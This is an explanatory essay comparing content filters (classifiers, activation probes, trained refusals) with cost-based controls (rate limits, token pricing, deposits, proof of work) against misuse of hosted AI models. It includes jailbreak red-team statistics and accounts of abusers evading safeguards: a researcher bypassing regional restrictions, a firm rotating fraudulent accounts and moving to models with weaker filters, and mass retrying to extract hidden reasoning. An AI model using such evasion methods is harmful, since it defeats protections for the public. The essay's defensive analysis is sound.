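# Filtering content or raising costs: two ways to control misuse of deployed AI models

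## The two approaches and where each acts on a request

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large AI models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Customers send text to the model and get text back. Some use that access to write scams, break into computers or, in the case the companies worry about most, look for help with a biological weapon. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can intervene at several points.

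Controls on misuse fall roughly into two families. Content filtering, which some writers call semantic filtering, judges a request or an answer by its meaning. Cost-based controls ignore meaning and make the model more expensive, slower or riskier to use. Users notice content filters more because they run into refusals. The idea of charging everyone a little to stop a few predates these models and goes back to a dispute about postage for email. In practice, the large providers use both kinds of control at once, and telling their effects apart takes some care.

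### One request, from sign-up to review

Suppose a stranger wants to go through the API, the interface that other programs use, to question Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models.

The stranger needs an account, and the provider may want to know who is behind it. This is identity verification, or know-your-customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, though only for certain uses. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has a similar check and adds a rule that probably matters more than the selfie: one person can verify only one account or organisation. After a ban, an abuser who wants a verified account again needs somebody else's papers. (Those who fail the check keep whatever access they already had.)

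Payment comes next. Metered pricing charges for each unit of use, normally a token, which is a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received.

The account also has a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens it may use in a given time. OpenAI limits both per minute and per day, and blocks further requests once any of these limits is reached. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that refills continuously. On Fable 5.2, the lowest standard tier gets 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute, with a spending cap of $500 a month. A customer using the full allowance would spend $8 a minute and reach the cap in about an hour, so the cap restricts sustained use far more than the rate limit does.

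New customers may start with even lower limits until they have some history. These limits reflect account reputation, which is the trust a provider gives an account because of its age, record, payments and verified identity. OpenAI raises an organisation's tier as its total credit purchases grow, whereas Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* rules out deposits and purchases as a way to get higher limits.

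Proof of work, which requires the user's machine to solve a computing puzzle before the server accepts a request, would also act at this point. *Security Without Detection* (2025) estimates that such a scheme for small networked devices would cost an attacker $3.20 in computing and $144 in time for 10,000 attempts. These figures are miscalculated, and the paper's own inputs give about $0.32 and $1,444. In both versions, nearly all the cost is waiting time valued at $50 an hour, which an attacker can avoid by leaving a script to run overnight.

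The first check on the question itself is an input classifier, a smaller model trained to score text for danger. The score does not stop a request by itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a published classifier of this type, leaves it to the application to block the request, send it to another model, ask for clarification, log it or pass it to a human. Anthropic's classifiers run on every Fable request and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they also read files, stored memory and search results, so a document can trigger them even when the typed message would not. If the biology classifier flags a request, an API customer gets a refusal by default. Customers who have set up a fallback, and people using Anthropic's own apps on their default settings, usually get an answer from Opus 5 instead, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology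 safeguards* (2026) describes as less capable in biology.

If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it, because feedback from human or AI raters during training taught it not to answer harmful queries. This trained refusal has improved a good deal. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts written to get round refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training is the first line of defence but is too weak to stand alone, which is why separate classifiers have become standard around frontier models.

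An output classifier checks the model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two kinds. Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal state as it writes and can stop it partway through. The other kind scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe text in real time.

Review comes last. OpenAI's automated systems search across conversations for patterns that aren't visible at any single moment, and Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. If a filter keeps blocking the same user, the provider can warn them, temporarily reduce their access, or ban them, according to *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for the research organisation GovAI.

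In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty controls that act when someone uses a model and found working commercial technology for fifteen of them. The rating means only that the technology exists at a major provider. Ansari is much less positive about the controls against determined adversaries, and considers them ready only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

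### A test that divides them

One can tell the two approaches apart by changing a request's meaning while keeping the sender, the timing, and the lengths of the request and answer the same. If the control acts as before, it is cost-based, and if its action depends on the meaning, it is a content filter. The lengths must stay fixed because longer requests and answers cost more whatever they are about.

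| Control | When only the meaning changes | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model may answer one version and decline the other | Content filter |
| Input or output classifier | The score changes, and perhaps the decision | Content filter |
| Rate limit | Same count against the quota | Cost-based |
| Per-token price | Same bill | Cost-based |
| Proof of work | Same puzzle | Cost-based |
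| Identity check | Same documents | Cost-based |
| Ban after flagged content | The flag, and so the ban, may disappear | Hybrid |

The ban is a hybrid because a content filter triggers it, but it controls misuse by raising costs. An identity check is also a hybrid if the provider asks for identification only after a suspicious question.

The oddest hybrid of the two approaches is charging for blocked requests. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer pays for some requests that a classifier stops before the model writes anything. The stated aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. The charge applies to biology, work on competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, all categories where Anthropic measures few false positives. It does not apply to computer intrusion or general harms. At Fable 5.2's input price, a 400-token question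 that the biology classifier stops costs its sender about a third of a cent, or $32 for ten thousand tries. That is a nuisance to someone running an automated search for gaps, but negligible for someone asking a single question.

OpenAI has a hybrid that works in the reverse direction, using the sender's record to set how strict the content filter is. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Trusted access eases restrictions instead, giving vetted users capabilities or looser filters that the public does not get.

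The test resembles a distinction about communication in general. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) separates content, the "what" of a message, from context, its "who, why, where, when, and how", and admits in a footnote that the split is an oversimplification. The "why" is hard to apply here because a sender's purpose is part of the context, yet a content filter has to guess it from the text, and an account record does not contain it either.

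### Three kinds of cost and when they deter

Abusers face costs per request, costs per account and a penalty when caught. The per-request costs are token charges, waiting and puzzles. The per-account costs are signing up, passing an identity check and building a history. The abuser bears these once and can spread them over all the requests made from that account. The penalty includes the lost account, any forfeited balance and, rarely, legal trouble. A large part of it is usually the replacement cost, which is the money and time it takes to get a working account after a ban. If fake accounts are easy to get, the penalty is therefore small, and an abuser can divide the traffic among hundreds of them.

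Abuse continues while

G > c + e + pS

where G is the expected gain, c the price of the requests, e the effort, p the chance of detection and S the penalty.

Security economists use similar formulas. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an attacker's payoff is the probability of success times the value of the target, minus the cost of attacking. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks remain worthwhile as long as the benefit times the chance of escaping detection exceeds the cost. Neither formula contains a separate penalty; an attacker who fails loses the prize and the outlay. The formulas are useful mainly because they show where a content filter acts. It reduces the chance of success, which shrinks G on the left side, while cost-based controls add to the right side.

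In an invented example, a scammer wants 10,000 personalised messages, each using 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, each message costs 2.4 cents, for a total of $240. The scammer's effort is worth another $60. There is also a one-in-five chance that review catches the account after the messages have gone out, and losing the account would cost $100, which adds an expected $20. The scammer expects the scam to bring in $500, more than the total expected cost of $320, and so goes ahead.

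Doubling the token price would stop it by raising the total to $560, but honest customers would also pay double. Even if review caught the account every time, the total would be $400, which is not enough. If detection stayed at one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $1,000 to stop it.

A content filter could also block some of the messages before the model produces any output. Each message that gets through earns 2.6 cents after its token price, and together these messages must cover the remaining $80. If the scammer does not retry, the filter therefore has to block about 70% of all messages to make the scam unprofitable. If the provider also charges for the input of blocked requests, blocking 60% is enough. (Anthropic's published rules would probably not bill these refusals, since scams seem to fall under general harms.) Small charges and imperfect filters can reinforce each other,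 at least against someone sensitive to small costs.

A penalty deters less when detection is rare. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) calculates how large the penalty must be in supply chains where a firm forfeits a deposit if caught lying. Leaving price and effort aside, the penalty must be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain if detection also cancels the gain, or more than 1/p times the gain if the cheat keeps it, where p is the chance of detection. At a 50% chance of detection, those factors are 1 and 2. At 1% they are 99 and 100, so a ban that costs an abuser $100 offsets about one dollar of gain. The paper treats the case where the cheat keeps the gain as the safer one to design for, and that case also fits a review that happens after the model has answered.

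Deterrence can also be partial. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker who chooses how hard to search for a software flaw before the defender finds it. The attacker gives up entirely only when the product of two defensive rates exceeds vr/c, where v is the value of the attack, r the productivity of the search and c its cost per unit of effort. Below that threshold, a higher cost still reduces the attacker's effort. If the chance of compromise starts at 50%, doubling c lowers it to about 29% under the model's formula. But an AI model that doubles r, the attacker's productivity, cancels that improvement.

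G should count only what the abuser gains over the next best option. Suppose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run beyond the reach of its maker's filters, prices and bans, writes equally good scam messages for less money. The scammer then gains almost nothing from using Fable, and a modest charge will drive the scam elsewhere without preventing it, which is called substitution. The corresponding measure for harm is uplift, which is how much a model increases the harm, or its likelihood, beyond what the actor could do without it.

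### Four kinds of misuse

How much any of these controls can do depends on how many requests an abuser needs and what each is worth.

Bulk abuse, which covers scams, propaganda and abusive images, takes thousands of requests or more, each worth pennies to the abuser. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a toy model in which an attack's profit depends on the expected return from each victim, the number of victims and the fixed cost of preparing the attack. Most criminals therefore need many victims to make a profit, except those who target a few high-value victims.

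Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It takes a great many requests. A single answer is worth almost nothing, but the whole collection may be worth a lot to a rival developer. The text of a request is little help in detecting distillation, since a request for a worked solution in algebra looks the same from a student and from a copier. The volume of requests is a better signal. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a $500 monthly cap, which buys at most 12.5 million output tokens from Fable 5.2, while the $200,000 cap on its highest standard tier buys up to 5 billion. A copier therefore needs either many small accounts or one highly trusted account.

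Computer intrusion lies in between. An attacker may need many requests to find a flaw and build a working exploit, but one success can be valuable and reusable. The toy model also applies here. An exploit for software with ten million users does not take a thousand times as much work as one for software with ten thousand, so popular targets are worth the effort. OpenAI judges that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. These abilities both lower e and raise G.

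Mass-casualty attacks, especially biological ones, need the fewest requests, and the value of each request to the attacker is hard to measure in money. One answer is unlikely to be enough. In its threat modelling, OpenAI treats severe harm as a chain of steps that must each succeed, with safeguards placed along the chain. But the number of requests could still be tiny by commercial standards, and a hundred answers of 5,000 tokens each from Fable 5.2 cost only $20.

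## The case for filtering by content

Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few dozen replies, too few for a price or a rate limit to matter. The main argument for content filtering is that a filter that recognises the request might block even the first reply. The strength of this argument depends on how accurately a filter can sort requests and what trade-offs that accuracy requires, and both have changed a good deal since early 2025.

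### How a filter reaches a decision

The first filter is the main model's own refusals, which developers train using example refusals and raters' feedback. Clifford writes that OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users still jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release. Refusal has improved since then, but not with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. In the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

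A separate classifier has a single task, and the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Someone must first write down what it should catch. Anthropic calls its written rules a constitution. They list harmful and permitted kinds of content, and a language model uses them to generate many example conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues also trained on altered versions of these examples and on large amounts of harmless text, to reduce false refusals. Distinguishing harmful content from permitted content sometimes requires outside knowledge. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic got a list of risk indicators from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, whose staff had spent a year testing Claude. The indicators separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine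 or policy.

Once trained, the classifier scores live traffic. Older systems used one classifier for the question and another for the answer, and neither received the other's text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer design, called an exchange classifier. This classifier first scores the question by itself, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always together with the question, so it can stop an answer partway through.

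Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, so the first check is now usually a probe. As a model writes each token it produces long lists of numbers, its activations, at every layer. A linear probe weights those numbers, adds them up and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one of Google's open-weight models, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

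A probe this simple has two problems. First, one odd token can set it off, so the team averages its scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a running average in deployment. Second, each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge the conversation as it unfolds. If two conversations open identically and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would teach the probe to give the harmless opening even odds of being harmful. The team therefore gives most of the weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. With both changes, and with activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a stored set of some 7,000 exchanges with red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system. A stored set is an easier test than live attackers, who can adapt to the probe.

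Doubtful exchanges go on to a second check that takes more computing. In Anthropic's system of January 2026, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5,500 of every 100,000 to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, and refuses about 50 exchanges, fewer than 1% of those the probe passed on. This arrangement works because a false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two classifiers of the same kind.

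Finally, someone has to choose the score at which the filter refuses a request. The team usually set this threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more innocent requests, which make up most of the refusals because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A million requests would then contain ten such attempts, and a filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic would refuse 500 requests. Even if it caught all ten attempts, 490 of the refusals would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attempt could do.

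### What the measurements show

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers paired an input classifier with an output classifier that could stop an answer midway. Testers spent thousands of hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. This is a sensible target because a person planning an attack needs many answers and can't count on finding a new phrasing that works for each one. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing bill, and Cunningham and colleagues write that the refusals and the added expense limited its use.

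Their own tests used the same design. Red-teamers were given eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and offered a bounty for a strategy that got the model to answer them. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half of what an unprotected model would score. A strategy counted as high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

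| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the best-supported result. The newest system adds less than 1% to the cost of serving a model, assuming the old pair still added about 23%.

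Refusals did fall, but most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The paper compares the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, a more than sevenfold difference. But the old pair of classifiers, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two that came just before it.

The evidence of robustness is encouraging but limited. One high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is a low rate. But if the newest system were as weak as the oldest, we would expect only three or four in that many attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%, treating attempts as independent. The questions, the bounties and the protected models also changed between rounds. Against the old pair, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average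 of 27 hours each. They found one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the newest system in about 1,736 hours. Bounty hunters also failed against the system just before the newest, but experts outside the programme succeeded with a lot of effort and automated tools. Bounty results therefore measure what fairly skilled people do for prize money, and a state laboratory could presumably do better.

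Even a successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks of the kind that had beaten the old classifiers and used them to ask Claude Opus 4 hard science questions from a standard test. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. In the deterrence formula, a filter that fails to stop an abuser can still raise the effort and reduce the gain. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that a cleverer attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

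The public evidence on the models on sale in late 2026 is less detailed. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sign of a jailbreak of "critical severity" in Fable 5.1. It had also chosen a wider safety margin for computer intrusion while it worked on the classifiers, so it expected to keep blocking some harmless uses. Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. These filters matter a great deal because Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the public version differs from the one for vetted users only in its safeguards.

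### The argument and its weak points

The case for filtering rests on four claims, each partly right: the harm comes from what the model provides, a filter burdens only what it flags, a filter can act on the first request, and it improves with retraining.

Some text, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, is as dangerous in the hands of a customer with a ten-year payment history as in those of a stranger. A provider that withholds it from everyone does not need to tell them apart. The claim weakens quickly outside such clear cases, because the same answer may help a vaccine developer or a weapons programme, and the text often does not show which of them is asking. Anthropic accepts this limit and aims its biology classifier at keeping known weapons of catastrophic potential out of the reach of novices. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that two research projects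 on venoms and toxins went largely unimpeded, by design.

A filter that refuses 0.05% of exchanges and adds under 1% to computing costs leaves service unchanged for nearly everybody, which no general price rise could do. But false refusals affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and a biologist can be refused repeatedly even when the average refusal rate is tiny. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so most of what the filter had been blocking was material that Anthropic was prepared to allow about two months later.

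A filter can block an abuser's first request without any record of earlier misuse, which is the advantage hardest for cost-based controls to match. By the time a ban comes, the abuser may already have the answer, and even a large penalty does little to deter someone who plans to use the account once. The weakness of a filter is that it lets abusers test one request after another without penalty. If a filter missed one attempt in a thousand at random, someone making a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real misses are not random, because a thousand versions of an ineffective method may all fail, while an effective one keeps working until the developer retrains the classifier. Anthropic's September report describes an AI laboratory that sent more than twelve thousand requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The great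 majority failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

The remedy is to count failed attempts and act on the account that makes them, which goes beyond pure content filtering. A filter can stop a first request on its own, but against a patient opponent it also needs controls that make repeated attempts harder. The 1,736 hours are impressive mainly because of the effort they represent. Automating the search reduces that effort, and the experts who beat the earlier system did use automation.

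Retraining works, at least against attacks the developer knows about. In mid-2026 a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when the model returned at the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A written constitution makes such repairs quick, since the developer can add a category and generate new examples. Anthropic has also automated part of the search for weaknesses. It compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, a period that covered three generations of its production classifiers against biological weapons, or about one every seven weeks.

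Developers can train a model against an attack only after someone has found it, and a 99% success rate against a known technique doesn't predict how well the model will resist the next one. Some scam victims will lose money in the weeks before the model is retrained, and when the misuse involves a weapon that could kill thousands, retraining after the first failure may be too late. Retraining also doesn't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several open-weight Llama models for under $200, and users of such models can often remove the surrounding filters by changing a few lines of code.

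Filters can also fail simply because nobody turns them on. Anthropic first released models with biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025. For the next eleven months, 133 million conversations between its contractors and the models went unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. None of the laboratory measurements apply to those conversations, which are a good reason to want other safeguards as well. Anthropic's report on the safeguards it introduced in 2025 lists later review of conversations, access controls, bug bounties, threat intelligence and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, all used alongside the live classifiers.

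### Abusers who ran into the filters

Red-team results show what people can do when paid to break a filter. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some idea of what happens when real abusers encounter one. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage to dating scams. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or the Mythos models. The abusers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which have lighter safeguards.

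This is suggestive, but the report presents only selected cases from among those Anthropic noticed. Fable 5 was also new for much of the period, and criminals with a working setup may have been slow to change it. Two individual cases are more informative.

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had bypassed its regional restrictions and was using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. The plan included engineering mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, which would have produced a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases meant harm, and such work can help detect a natural pandemic early. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5.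 These were two of the weakest models Anthropic offered.

Anthropic credits the classifiers that block this kind of work on its stronger models, and estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help: data analysis, study design, and suggestions for experiments. If that is right, the filter was valuable because it reduced the uplift, even though it did not stop the project. However, Anthropic's account does not describe the researcher trying a stronger model and failing, so habit or price could explain some of the choice of a weaker one. In a clearer case from the same report, the classifier stopped every exchange about a grant application for work that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The people behind the platform involved then arranged to send such requests to a competitor's model.

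The other case concerns Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models by giving them security puzzles and collecting the answers. It started with Fable but eventually gave up on it after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model. Anthropic observed that they switched specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

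This is better evidence than the bird-flu case because the motive is on record. Zhipu had money, skilled staff and a supply of fraudulent accounts. It rotated through 273 accounts in one ten-day campaign against another Claude model. Neither prices nor bans had kept it away from Claude, but a content filter made one ability not worth pursuing on one model. The filter did not keep Zhipu from getting similar material elsewhere, and the benefit to the world depends on how much worse the substitute was. The filter was a success for Anthropic, which aimed to protect Fable's abilities.

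The classifiers did not stop one customer of a covert reseller from having Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour and covered the hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge of how these viruses evade the immune system could help someone preserve or strengthen that ability. Anthropic concludes from cases like this that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard, and that the safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to trusted users. This is a significant concession from the company with perhaps the most published work on classifiers, but it concerns dual-use work at the margins. Anthropic still describes the filters as robust in the areas they were built to restrict.

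### Releases that wait for better filters

Two months later, Anthropic made a larger concession. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. He disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

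This pause on release is separate from the delay that made the headlines, in which Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting the model from theft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The training delay has an end date, which Amodei may extend, while the pause on release depends on the classifiers. Anthropic had also held Mythos back earlier, for four months, on safety grounds, according to a statement by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Nolan also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

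Filters need a lower miss rate as models become more capable, so the pause is not evidence that the filters have got worse. The January 2026 figures came from a system guarding Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model. A miss rate that is tolerable when a model can offer only clerical help may be intolerable when it can stand in for an expert. This is the most serious difficulty for the argument that filters improve with retraining, because they have to improve as fast as the models do, and by Anthropic's own account they have not. When GPT-4 was the state of the art, Clifford warned that unreliable safeguards might one day become the bottleneck for releasing more dangerous models.

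A defender of filtering can fairly reply that Anthropic chose to wait for better classifiers rather than rely on higher prices or tighter rate limits to make the new models safe to sell. This suggests that the company sees no substitute for judging content when it comes to preventing the worst harms. But the passage gives no figure for the standard the classifiers must meet, so outsiders can't tell how far they are from meeting it. The pause also complicates the claim that a filter burdens only what it flags, because until the classifiers are good enough, everyone who would have used the new models has to do without them, including people who would never have asked about a virus.

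## The case for charging every request: limits, prices and proof of work

People who favour cost-based controls start from the fact that a rate limit only counts requests, so it needs no retraining when somebody finds a new jailbreak. The provider doesn't have to read private messages, write a constitution of forbidden topics, choose a threshold for blocking content, or decide whether a question about toxins comes from a pharmacologist. Users can't get past the limit through persuasion, or by translating or encoding their text. Computing puzzles require even less of the user. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that they need no personal data and no interaction.

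The rest of the case is economic, and it assumes that abuse requires many requests. A small charge on each request barely affects someone who asks a model ten questions a day, but it adds up for someone who sends ten million. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agents on the web, makes the usual argument that large-scale abuse becomes more expensive if each request requires a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. A server that demands a solution before committing any resources also protects its own capacity.

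### Why most abuse needs volume

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research has made the fullest argument for that assumption. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he objects to the traditional approach of defending against every possible attack, which suits high-security settings but not the two billion internet users whom criminals attack for money. Those criminals have limited gains and real costs, they need to expect a profit, and above all their techniques have to scale.

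Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. The cost of a scalable attack, such as a bulk email, hardly depends on how many people the attacker tries, while a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so a targeted attacker has to make up the difference by choosing victims worth far more than average. That works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. Herley offers this as a reason so few users seem to be harmed each year, even though many neglect basic precautions.

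A charge on every request makes the attacker in a scalable attack pay for each victim. The attacker then has expenses like those of a targeted attacker, but the victims are not as rich. The charge does little against an attack aimed at one valuable target, since a thief who hopes to take $100,000 from a company will be willing to spend a few dollars on tokens.

Language models complicate the distinction because a fraudster who once spent an hour researching each victim can now have a model do it for pennies, and so can target many more people. But the model's price, which the provider sets, is then a large part of the cost per victim. Charges could therefore matter more for this kind of fraud than they did for ordinary spam.

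### Limits on speed

A common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket. (The tokens here are permits to make a request and have nothing to do with fragments of words.) Each account has a bucket that holds at most B permits and refills at r permits a second until it is full. A request removes one permit, and if the bucket is empty the request has to wait or the server rejects it. Over any period of t seconds, the account can make at most

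B + rt

requests. With B = 60 and r = 1, a user who has been away can send 60 requests at once and then one a second, which allows at most 3,660 in the first hour and 86,460 in a day.

People tend to work in bursts, which a large B accommodates. A script that runs all day soon uses up B and is then limited by r. If the provider keeps B at 60 but refills only one permit a minute, a person can still ask 60 questions in quick succession, while the script gets 1,500 requests a day instead of 86,460. The limit therefore restricts the script far more than the person, without requiring the provider to inspect what either of them wrote.

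For language models, a request can remove one permit for each token of text it uses. Fable 5.2's lowest standard tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, which refills at about 1,667 a second. If the bucket holds one minute's allowance, a person who wants a hundred answers of 5,000 tokens each gets the first 20 immediately and the other 80 within four minutes. Someone copying the model who wants a billion output tokens would need almost seven days at that rate, even ignoring the spending cap. But the limit applies to each account, so a hundred accounts sharing the work would finish in an hour and forty minutes.

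### Prices and refundable deposits

A metered price, unlike a rate limit, sets no ceiling on use. It deters requests that are worth less to the sender than the price, though supporters often describe it as a charge on volume. A software company may willingly pay for millions of requests a month because each saves an engineer some time. An abuser gives up when each request brings in less than it costs, however many they send.

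In their 2004 paper *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton put the price of sending spam at about 0.005 cents a message and the response rate at roughly 0.003%, or one sale for every 33,000 messages. The personalised scam message from Fable 5.2 in the earlier example cost 2.4 cents, 480 times as much. At the same response rate, the tokens alone would cost $800 per sale. The most profitable product in Laurie and Clayton's examples, a mobile phone contract, earned about $85, so personalised messages would need a response rate more than nine times as high to break even on it.

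The spammer can avoid nearly all of this cost by having the model write one message and sending it a million times. A price per token deters only abuse that needs new text for each victim, and only if no cheaper model can write that text well enough.

Refundable deposits spare honest customers most of the cost. The customer puts down a sum D and gets it back after an agreed time unless the provider finds abuse. An honest customer loses the interest on the money, plus D times the small chance f of forfeiting it by mistake. An abuser also loses the interest, plus D times the chance p of detection:

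honest cost = iTD + fD  abuser's cost = iTD + pD

where i is the yearly interest rate and T the number of years the provider holds the money. Take a $100 deposit held for six months at 5% interest, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrongful forfeit and a one-in-five chance of catching an abuser. The honest customer expects to lose $2.60 and the abuser $22.50. An ordinary price would take the same amount from both.

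The invented scammer in the first section, who faced the same one-in-five chance of detection, would have stopped only if the penalty exceeded $1,000. Losing the account already cost the scammer $100, so a deposit of about $900 would be enough. The deposit would cost an honest customer around $23 over six months, provided they had $900 to spare.

Email had a commercial deposit scheme, IronPort's Bonded Sender, which Laurie and Clayton mention as a possible way of vouching for large mailing lists. In any such scheme, somebody has to decide when a customer forfeits the money. Forfeiture for an unpaid bill or a duplicate account still ignores what the customer's messages say, while forfeiture for a scam message depends on a content filter or a human reader, both of which make mistakes. A large deposit makes those mistakes expensive for honest customers.

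### Proof of work

Proof of work requires computation instead of payment. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 to combat junk email. The sender's computer would have to compute a moderately hard function of the message before the recipient would accept it. In the original scheme, a central authority held a secret key. As Laurie and Clayton explain the idea, an ordinary sender can easily spare the computing time because the machine is idle anyway, but computing time is finite, so a spammer would run out.

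Adam Back independently invented a version without a central authority, called Hashcash, in 1997, and later described it in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. The sender hashes the recipient's address, the time and a counter, changing the counter until the result begins with k zeros. Each try has a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so the sender needs 2^k tries on average, while the recipient can check the answer with a single hash. Including the address stops the sender from using the same solution on somebody else. Including the time lets the recipient reject old solutions, and the recipient keeps a list of used ones to catch repeats.

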